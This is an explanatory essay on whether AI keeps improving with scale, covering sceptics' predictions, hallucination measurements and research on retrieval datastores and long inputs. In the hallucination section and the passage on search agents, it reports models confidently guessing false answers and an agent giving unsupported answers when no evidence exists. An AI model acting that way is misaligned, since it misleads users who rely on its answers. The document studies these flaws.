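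Some forecasts were accurate. In a review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. Their only large miss that year was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they were 20 points too low. Their errors were larger for 2026, when both companies' losses began to fall faster.

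Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between that pace and the older, slower one, but the faster pace continued. Anyone who expected measured progress to slow over those 18 months was wrong, although 18 months of data aren't enough to predict how much longer the trend will last. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

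## Why do some researchers expect scale alone to fall short?

Several prominent AI researchers expect scale alone to fall short, even though models keep improving. Most of these sceptics think that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Headlines often overstate this as a claim that progress is ending. The sceptics could be right even if every larger model is better than the last and earns its developer money. Whether scaling still brings gains is a separate question, and the evidence from 2026 bears on it much more directly.

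| Date | Researcher | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | Scaling will not lead to AGI, which needs new architectures |
| July 2024 | Sara Hooker, then head of a research lab at the AI company Cohere | Compute alone may well not produce the next advances |
| 2025 | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | Scaling language models will not be enough for human-level AI |
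| 25 November 2025 | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI | Another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything |
| 28 November 2025 | Sutskever | Scaling will keep improving models, but "something important" will still be missing |
| February 2026 | Hooker | Making models bigger "is done", and nobody will quadruple a model's size in the next year |
| September 2026 | LeCun | Language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence |

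Hooker comes closest to saying that scaling is no longer worthwhile, and even she excludes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning from that claim. Hooker, LeCun and Sutskever now lead companies pursuing other approaches, so they have a commercial interest in scale alone falling short. The heads of the companies that scale the most have the opposite interest.

### Small models that beat large ones

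Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, compared models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Llama-3 8B (8B means 8 billion parameters) easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B. Over two years, more and more of the models above 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

Her explanation is that better methods can replace size. Developers can remove duplicates and poor text from the training data, train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model reason step by step. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, adds that such techniques need little extra training compute. If so, size is often a poor guide to a model's ability.

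But newer models are usually built with better methods, whatever their size. BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, so that comparison can't separate the effect of size from two years of progress. The leaderboard trend has the same problem. The best small model's score can only rise over time, so a large model built with old methods becomes easier to beat. A fair test compares models released at the same time and built with similar methods. In Zhang and colleagues' study of open models, the larger ones kept a clear lead on academic knowledge even in the newest group, although small models nearly caught up in maths.

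Parameters are also only one input to scaling. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* points out that overtraining lets developers increase compute without making a model bigger. Llama 3 70B, for example, used far more training compute than Llama 2 70B, with the same number of parameters. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla used with almost nine times as many parameters. Distilled models also depend on the compute used for the larger models they were distilled from.

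Hooker's main example still holds despite this objection. Training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens took about five times as much compute as training Llama-3 8B, yet Falcon performed worse. Better data and methods must have made up the difference for Llama.

By February 2026 she had gone further, saying in The Indian Express' *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’* (2026) that scaling laws were "broken" and that developers could no longer get gains by scaling the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. When the interviewer pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive still saw gains from pretraining, she agreed that there might be some, but said her point was that developers would no longer multiply the size of their models every year.

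OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell faster than it had in years. If "broken" means that pretraining no longer produces better models, the claim was wrong within months. The forecast about size is harder to check because the leading companies keep their parameter counts secret. Hooker could still be right about size, since Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms.

She also said that RL needs far less compute than pretraining. That used to be true, but Grok 4 was apparently already an exception.

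Her criticism of scaling laws as forecasts is more convincing. The laws predict pretraining loss fairly well but are much less reliable for predicting performance on the tasks people care about. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models. This makes it risky to promise that a given amount of compute will produce a particular ability, though extra compute may still help.

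Hooker's argument may matter most to people who buy AI. Raffel mentions many reports of downloadable models that run on modest home computers and, with a good harness, perform nearly as well at agentic coding as the best closed models of late 2025. The economic ceiling may already be close for the work those models can do.

### Text and the physical world

LeCun thinks language models learn the wrong thing, because they predict text and text describes the world only in part. Someone who has never read any physics still knows that a glass pushed off a table will fall and probably break, and can use that knowledge to plan. LeCun doubts that a system can get this kind of understanding from predicting words, no matter how much text it is trained on.

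He illustrates this with a calculation in Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese report. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If vision brings two megabytes a second to the brain, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes, which is nearly twice as much data as the model, and almost none of it is text.

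However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing, while a physics textbook contains far more to learn in only a few megabytes. People who are blind from birth also understand the physical world well, though they learn about it through touch and movement, which language models lack as well. Text does leave out a lot of experience, but we can't conclude from the byte counts that a system needs all of it.

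LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. As Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains, JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that leaves out irrelevant detail, then makes predictions about the summary rather than about raw data, such as the next word or the colour of each pixel. In a video of a tree in the wind, it wouldn't have to predict the position of every leaf. LeCun wants to use JEPA in a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action so that an agent can compare plans before it acts.

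There is some evidence that this works. A robot running Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command. But such systems can so far plan only short, specific tasks, and nobody has shown one that does general intellectual work better than a language model.

Robots still struggle with the physical world. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks, compared with about 89% in simulation. This supports LeCun's view that real homes are hard, but it is weaker evidence against language models, since a robot can also fail because of its hands, sensors or lack of practice.

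The usual reply is that a model has to represent some of the world to predict text about it. Predicting the end of a detective story, for instance, is easier if you can work out who did it. Transformer agrees that frontier models have built complex representations of language, and notes that several frontier companies are working on world models. Developers could therefore accept much of LeCun's criticism and keep scaling, adding video and robot data to the text.

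LeCun has not softened his view. In July 2026 he told a conference that large language models were a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he called their abilities very limited (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). That description is hard to defend in a year when AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. But mathematics requires little knowledge of how objects behave, so those results don't settle his prediction that language models will not lead to human-like intelligence.

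### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever's scepticism carries unusual weight because he helped make scaling popular. In November 2024, amid reports that progress from pretraining had stalled, he told Reuters that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever, according to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*. A year later, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that it was now time for research again, "just with big computers".

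He explained that companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. More data and compute reliably gave a better model, while research might give nothing. So every company scaled, until there were more companies than ideas. He doesn't think testing a new idea takes the largest computers. Researchers built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

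Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, and he also thinks more compute helps a company build the best possible system.

Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever clarified that current methods would keep improving without stalling, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The progress of 2026 therefore doesn't contradict him. Some of it fits his prediction, since both OpenAI and Anthropic credit research as well as compute. No company has yet made a hundredfold increase from the 2025 level, so his remark about one is untested.

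The companies that scale the most have never relied on scale alone. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that scaling is about half of the company's effort. The same article says some researchers already felt something was missing when GPT-4 came out. They were right in that reasoning models and tool use came later and helped enormously. But reasoning models took less than two years to find, so a missing idea may not delay progress for long.

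### How much less data do people need?

Sutskever thinks models lack the ability to generalise, or apply what they have learned to new situations. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first, because they have practised on every available problem, so their scores overstate how well they will do elsewhere. He suspects that developers make this worse by choosing RL tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

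People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 110 million by the age of 15. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens receives roughly 15 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. This comparison and LeCun's calculation that a four-year-old has received more data than the model can both be right, because the child receives very few words but a great deal of visual data.

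Evolution may explain part of the gap. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so babies are probably born with useful wiring for both. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People learn those quickly too, so he concludes that the brain has a better general way of learning. He admits that neurons may do more computation than we think, so the advantage could come partly from compute.

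Driving is a popular example, though a less clear one. Transformer's writer passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. But Waymo's total counts every mile its cars have driven, rather than the minimum they needed to learn, and the company needs its cars to handle rare accidents that most learners never encounter. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap, though probably not by enough to remove it.

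Larger models learn more from the same text, but the Chinchilla formula suggests that scale can't close the gap. Even a model of unlimited size would need about 23% of Chinchilla's text to match its loss under the formula's 2022 constants, or 13% under the 2024 constants. That reduces the text needed by a factor of four to eight, while the gap is a factor of more than 100,000. The better training methods that Kim and colleagues tested might reduce it by another factor of about five. The formula describes one way of training, so a new method could do much better, but that improvement would come more from research than from scale.

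People also keep learning after their education ends. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training is over, so it doesn't get better at a job by doing it. Hooker explains that putting past conversations into the prompt can help but leaves the parameters unchanged, and that retraining on new data takes a lot of compute. Sutskever would like to build a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which would know little at first and learn each job by doing it.

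Poor learning efficiency may still matter less for AI than for a person. Each new doctor has to study medicine from the beginning, but a company can train a model once and run millions of copies. That makes even very wasteful training worthwhile where data is plentiful or a program can check the answers. The advances in mathematics show how much this approach can achieve. It works less well for jobs with few examples and slow feedback, such as running a small company or getting to know a particular patient, which human-level AI would also have to do.

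### Can scale fix unreliable reasoning?

Marcus has argued for years that language models reason unreliably and that scaling can't fix it. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes him calling them "glorified memorization machines", which work because the internet contains answers to most common questions. On this view, a bigger model trained on more text fails less often on ordinary questions because it has memorised more cases, but there will always be questions unlike any it has memorised, and it will keep failing at those.

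In an earlier essay, Marcus listed several ways scaling could fail, including that data or compute might run out. A manuscript he was contributing to estimated that solving BIG-bench, a large set of varied tasks, by scaling would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. That estimate was far too high. By 2024, the best models answered more than 90% of the benchmark's hard subset correctly, and all the world's data centres used much less electricity than the manuscript had estimated.

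He also suggested that some tasks might not improve with scale at all. His example was a test of implied meaning, in which a model has to work out that "I wore gloves" means "no" as an answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?". Many large models did little better than chance. The researchers later found that models tuned to follow instructions did much better. Size alone had not been enough, but the improvement came from a change in training and didn't require a new architecture.

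In March 2026, Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that scaling had not led to AGI, just as he had predicted. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said he expected someone to find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. Marcus took this as evidence that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling. It might be, but someone can expect a better architecture and still expect the current one to keep improving. Marcus's prediction has no date, and people disagree about what AGI means, so it may stay unsettled for a long time.

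Memorisation can't explain how models solved problems that nobody had solved before. Marcus has a stronger argument about reliability. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that a top model read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, in the same period that another AI system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutskever describes models that introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. A person who could do the harder work would rarely make such mistakes.

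Models also make false claims with confidence. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model did not answer correctly and finds the share on which it guessed instead of saying it didn't know.

| Model | Setting | Guessing rate, autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
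| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, so of the other 40 questions it answers about 24 wrongly and declines to answer 16. The second has a guessing rate of 4%, so it answers about two wrongly and declines to answer 38. The second is far easier to trust, even though both answer the same number correctly.

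These rates seem to result mostly from training choices. At least one large language model gets down to 4%, so guessing is not an unavoidable flaw of such models. Scale doesn't cure it either, because stronger models don't always guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon scores nine points higher than Argon on the firm's general index but guesses almost three times as often.

Developers can easily encourage guessing without meaning to. If training gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it loses nine points, the chance has to be above 90%.

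A model with a low guessing rate may also be so cautious that it withholds answers it would have got right. Nor does a low rate show that a model reasons well, which is the main subject of Marcus's criticism. A model can admit that it doesn't know a date and still miss a mistake in the middle of a long argument. Tools outside the model can partly remedy some reasoning errors. Dubach notes that leading developers now connect their models to ordinary programs such as Python interpreters, which do the same calculation correctly every time.

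### The AI100 report

Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel, which included Hooker.

Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the AI100 report's takeaways in full. The first is that scaling drove the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is running into limits on data and compute, and that the frontier is moving towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel considers new high-quality data scarce and compute for frontier models too expensive. The panel expects the next phase to depend on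 better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

Constantin's headline makes a stronger claim than the takeaways. Longer reasoning also uses more compute, so the panel is partly describing a move from one kind of scaling to another. The panel also doesn't predict a slowdown. According to the last takeaway, the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, and the next five will be just as surprising if that pace continues.

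The report came out on 10 November 2026, 12 days before OpenAI published its loss curve and more than three weeks before Anthropic did. The panel is probably right that data and especially compute are limiting what developers can do. But both curves show that pretraining was still improving despite those limits.

The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its benefits don't show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. This claim is about whether the investment has paid off so far, and models could keep improving with scale whether or not it has.

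The newsletter AI Snake Oil compares the scaling of language models to the clock speeds of computer processors, which rose for years until manufacturers decided to stop competing on them. It suggested that models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left or none at all, and that scaling would end with a business decision that is very hard to predict.

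## Does retrieval keep helping as the document store grows?

A bigger datastore keeps helping as long as it adds passages that answer the questions people ask. But those gains shrink quickly, and irrelevant documents make the useful ones harder to find. Retrieval therefore has its own limits, which differ from the limits on training partly because developers can add documents without retraining the model. Being able to do this matters a lot for tasks such as predicting events.

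### From a question to an answer

*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompactDS, a datastore for large-scale retrieval. It holds 639 million documents, including web pages, textbooks, academic papers and maths sites, and contains about 380 billion words.

The team first cut the documents into 1.9 billion passages of up to 256 words. A small neural network called an encoder then turned each passage into a vector, in this case a list of 768 numbers. Encoders learn to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. For example, a question about a dishwasher's warranty should get a vector close to that of a passage about guarantees for kitchen appliances, even if the two share few words.

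The system encodes each question in the same way and looks for the passages whose vectors match it best. It scores each match by the inner product, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The vectors would take up about 5.4 terabytes in total, too much to keep in memory, so the team grouped similar vectors into clusters and stored compressed copies. Searching these takes less than a second but gives approximate results.

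The system therefore fetches 100 to 1,000 candidates and re-ranks them by comparing them again, using more detailed vectors from a stronger encoder. In a slower version, a language model reads the question with each candidate and scores how helpful the passage is. The system then puts the best three or ten passages before the question, with the most relevant one last, and the language model writes an answer.

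Many systems use keyword search instead of vectors, or combine the two. The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a document higher the more of the question's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. It needs no neural network, but it can't match "glasses" with "spectacles".

Retrieval can fail because the datastore lacks the answer, the search misses it, or the model uses the passages badly. Adding documents fixes only the first problem and can make the other two worse.

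### The trillion-token datastore

The claim that retrieval improves "without obvious saturation" comes from *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024). Most researchers at the time used datastores of a few billion tokens, usually Wikipedia. This team collected 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text, and tested random samples of different sizes. For each question, the model received the three best passages.

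The table shows results for Llama-2 7B. TriviaQA has trivia questions, Natural Questions has real Google searches, and MedQA has medical exam questions.

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Full datastore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |

On factual questions, retrieval made up for a model's smaller size. Llama-2 7B, retrieving from a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens, beat Llama-2 13B without retrieval on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On MMLU and MedQA, retrieval helped the 7B model much less, and it did not overtake the larger model. Shao and colleagues suspected that those tests needed more reasoning, as well as documents the datastore lacked, such as textbooks.

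Wikipedia alone gave at least about two thirds of the gain on every test. It gave all of the gain on Natural Questions, whose answers came from Wikipedia, so the right documents evidently mattered more than having a trillion tokens.

Perplexity showed the least sign of levelling off as the document store grew. On general text, it fell from 4.09 to 3.50 and was still falling at the largest store size. However, much of this gain came from passages that shared wording with the test text. The gain shrank when the team removed overlapping passages more strictly, but some of it remained even after they removed every passage that shared eight consecutive words with the test text.

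Building the datastore took little compute. An encoder with 177 million parameters processed each of the 1.4 trillion tokens once, which takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 170 times as much. But the retrieved passages lengthen the input, so each answer takes more compute.

Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) later found in *Less LLM, More Documents* that the gains level off. They divided 264 million web documents into 12 equal parts and added them to the datastore one at a time. With two parts, a 4-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter model that had one. But the benefit of doubling the datastore soon fell. On Natural Questions, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.7 points when the datastore doubled from one part to two, but only 0.9 points when it doubled from six to twelve.

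Ning and colleagues also found that a larger datastore helped by making it more likely that at least one of the eight passages given to the model contained the answer. The models used those passages about equally well at every datastore size. Once the datastore covers most of the facts people ask about, further web pages probably repeat them.

### Should a model train on text or search it?

A developer with a fixed amount of text can use it for training, put it in the datastore, or divide it between the two. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied this choice by training models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave the models datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection, and fitted this formula to the results:

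L = P − C × (N / 10^9)^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR / 10^9)

P is the loss without retrieval, which depends on parameters (N) and training tokens (D) as in the Chinchilla formula. Everything after the minus sign is the benefit of retrieval, and R is the number of tokens in the datastore. L falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer to a test question, so lower is still better. C, δ, ζ and η are constants that the team fitted separately for each of nine benchmarks.

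The benefit of retrieval shrinks as models get larger, at a rate set by δ, and as they train on more tokens per parameter, at a rate set by ζ. For Natural Questions, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, gets about a quarter of the benefit from the same datastore. Training on ten times as many tokens per parameter reduces the benefit to about 55%. Seven of the nine benchmarks show this pattern, probably because larger and better-trained models already know more of the answers.

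Whether the benefit of retrieval has a ceiling depends on which formula is used, as with the loss floor in pretraining. The logarithmic formula implies that retrieval doesn't saturate, because a logarithm never levels off. But the team also tried a version in which the benefit approaches a limit, and its predictions were almost as accurate, with an average error of 6.30% instead of 6.29%.

In the median case, models got 91% of the largest measured gain from retrieval with one datastore token per parameter. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that means a datastore of 1 billion tokens, and expanding it to 20 billion added little.

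Singh and colleagues calculated how many extra training tokens would improve a model as much as one token in the datastore. Below about five training tokens per parameter, the loss is still falling steeply, and a token helps more in training than in the datastore. Above that, each datastore token replaces more than one training token. A developer with 20 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model might therefore put about 1 billion in the datastore and train on the other 19 billion.

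The developer may be able to use the same text for both training and retrieval, though. When the datastore contained text from the model's own training data, the larger models kept 72% to 92% of the benefit. Models evidently can't recall much of the text they were trained on, and searching it later makes up for some of that.

The comparison also counts only text and leaves out compute. The encoder in this study had 8 billion parameters, so preparing the largest datastore for the 1-billion-parameter model took about half as much compute as training the model. For the smallest model, it took 12 times as much compute as training.

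The finding that larger models benefit less from retrieval reverses when we measure accuracy. On all six multiple-choice benchmarks where the team could fit the formula to error rates, larger and better-trained models gained more. Suppose the question is when people last walked on the Moon, and the search finds a history of the Apollo missions. A small model may give a higher probability to both 1972, the correct answer, and 1969, and still choose 1969. A stronger model is more likely to work out which date the question asks for. So the smaller benefit the formula predicts for larger models is weak evidence that retrieval will stop helping strong models, especially as the largest model studied had only 3 billion parameters.

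### When extra documents get in the way

In these studies, a larger datastore could contain answers that a smaller one lacked. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage by including every document needed to answer their 500 questions in the smallest datastore. The questions were about the records of a fictional company, and the smallest datastore also held misleading documents, such as ones that gave an outdated decision. The researchers then added the company's other documents, increasing the datastore from 1.7 million to 601 million tokens.

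| Method | 1,144 documents | 42,587 documents | 511,959 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 74.7 | 61.2 | 50.5 |
| Vector search | 58.1 | 40.7 | 29.9 |
| Agent browsing the files | 77.4 | 58.9 | 30.7 |

The scores combine correctness and completeness. All three methods got much worse, although the answers were in the datastore throughout. Vector search lost about half its score and keyword search about a third. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) also reports that vector search collects false matches faster than keyword-style search as the datastore grows.

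The test suits keyword search, because the questions contain exact names and the misleading documents are close in meaning to the right ones. Keyword search kept its lead over vector search when the team reworded the questions, but they tried this only with small datastores. The vector search also used a fairly small encoder. The ranking might change elsewhere, but there is less reason to doubt the decline. New pages on the open web often contain new answers, whereas in a company's archive the answer may be in a single document, and the search could return any of the others instead.

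### What vectors cannot represent

Vector search also has a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that vectors of a given length can't represent every combination of relevant documents. Suppose there are n documents and a search should be able to return any set of k of them, with each relevant document scoring at least 2γ higher than all the others. If every vector has d numbers and a length of 1 in the geometric sense, this is possible only if:

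(n choose k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The left side is the number of different sets of k documents. Each set needs its own question vector. For any two sets, each question vector must rank highly a document that the other must rank lower, so the two vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of one small ball, so there can be at most that many question vectors.

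With γ = 0.1, returning any pair from a million documents requires vectors of at least 12 numbers. Returning any set of 100 requires at least 425, and any set of 1,000 at least 3,296. Web-scale search mostly uses vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The bound therefore doesn't prevent searches for a few passages, but it can rule out some searches for long lists.

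The true requirement is higher than the bound. For every pair from 100 documents, the bound is 4 numbers per vector. The team still needed more than 18 when they adjusted the vectors directly to solve the task, without the added difficulty of encoding text.

They then built LIMIT, a test with real sentences. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, which always has two correct answers. These answers cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. The best vector models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 was almost perfect. But when the team replaced the items with synonyms in a smaller version, BM25's score fell by almost 90%, to below those of most of the vector models.

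LIMIT is weaker evidence of the mathematical limit than it first appears. In the smaller version, with only the 46 relevant documents, vectors of 12 numbers are enough in principle, yet models with far longer vectors failed too. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites later experiments in which the geometry was not the main cause of failure on LIMIT. The proof holds, but current vector models seem to fail mainly because training doesn't find vectors that would work. Better training could fix some of these failures. Developers can also use several vectors for each document or have a language model re-rank the results, neither of which the proof covers.

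### Distracting passages

Finding the right passage may not be enough if a misleading one comes with it. If someone asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, a search may return a sentence giving the birth date of his son, Robert Todd Lincoln. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading such passages are. They gave a model one irrelevant passage and told it to answer from the passage or decline. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model doesn't decline.

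Better search can make this problem worse. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those lower down, and re-ranking made the top ones more distracting still. A passage that looks relevant enough to pass two rounds of ranking will probably look relevant to the model too. Re-ranking still helps overall if it moves enough useful passages up the results.

A single bad document can make a model much less accurate. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), replacing one document with another that conflicted with the answer cut a model's accuracy on MedQA from 35.1% to 22.8%. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases where a model answered correctly from the relevant passages alone but incorrectly when a distracting passage was added. Passages on unrelated subjects are less harmful, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier research in which some of them helped.

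Developers can train models to resist distraction. Amiraz and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 7.5% when they trained on especially distracting passages instead of ordinary search results. A model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know probably matters too, and this tendency varies widely between current models.

### Questions that need reasoning

Retrieval helps least when the question already contains all the necessary facts. Singh and colleagues found almost no benefit on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, which didn't help with the arithmetic.

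But a better datastore can help with some difficult questions. The table shows how much CompactDS added to the scores of two Llama models on tests of academic knowledge, competition maths and science.

| Test | 8B, no retrieval | 8B with retrieval | 70B, no retrieval | 70B with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
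| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

The gains in maths could come from retrieving a worked example of a similar problem, or a theorem the model had not retained from training. The larger model gained less, and its GPQA scores fell in physics and biology as well as chemistry. GPQA has only 448 questions, so part of that drop could be due to chance.

Filtering helped more than size here. Lyu and colleagues kept only about a fifth of their original web text, and CompactDS still beat the 1.4-trillion-token datastore on MMLU using 4% of the memory. Training the encoder for harder questions also helps. *ReasonIR* (2025) reports that such an encoder raised a 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA score by 7.1 points with the same 1.4-trillion-token datastore. So the disappointing 2024 results on such questions were partly due to poor search.

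Better search may still improve results a lot. In one experiment with CompactDS, the team used the correct answers to pick the three most helpful passages out of 100 candidates. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on three sets of exam questions from 55.0 to 71.2, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval. A real system wouldn't have the answers, and some of the chosen passages may have pushed the model towards the right option by luck, so 71.2 is an optimistic limit.

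### Agents that search repeatedly

A single search has to find everything at once. An agent can read the first results, notice what is missing and search again. In the dishwasher case, it could find the model number on the receipt and then search for that model's warranty terms.

Early results of this approach were modest. On the hardest GPQA questions, the 2025 agent Search-o1 raised the score of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, from 58.1% to 63.6%. Lyu and colleagues got 63.1% from the same model with a single search of CompactDS.

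Wang and colleagues found a much larger benefit in their company archive, but only when the agent had a good search tool. One version of the agent could list folders, search for exact strings and open files. Another used BM25, starting with the original question and rewording it if necessary. The table compares them on the same 150 questions.

| Method | Score, smallest datastore | Score, full datastore | Tokens per question, full datastore |
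| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One keyword search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 5,800 |
| Agent browsing the files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 895,000 |
| Agent with keyword search | 90.1 | 69.4 | 101,000 |

In the full datastore, the browsing agent found at least one relevant document for only 39% of the questions, compared with 72% for a single keyword search. But when it did find one, it scored 85.9, compared with 73.8 for the single search. An agent that started from a ranked list kept most of that scoring advantage and found a relevant document for 78% of the questions.

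This agent beat a single search by nearly 15 points but used about 17 times as many tokens. It still lost 21 points as the datastore grew, so repeated searching reduces the harm from extra documents but doesn't remove it. When the archive contained no answer, models that searched once usually declined to answer, while the browsing agent sometimes kept searching until it gave an unsupported answer.

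### Could a model read everything instead?

Some models accept inputs of a million tokens or more, so a developer could skip the search and give the model every document. For a small collection, this can work better than vector search. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions from the smaller LIMIT test, and it answered every question correctly. The best vector models found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two results.

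Longer inputs can reduce a model's accuracy even when it can find the relevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the team inserted only blank spaces, so distracting text can't be the whole explanation.

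Stronger models were less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and only 1 on MMLU, and Gemini improved on GSM8K. All these models are now old, so the exact losses are a poor guide to current ones. Du and colleagues partly remedied the problem by having the model first copy out the relevant text, then answer from a new, shorter prompt. This method, itself a kind of retrieval, improved GPT-4o's results on a long-input benchmark by up to 4%.

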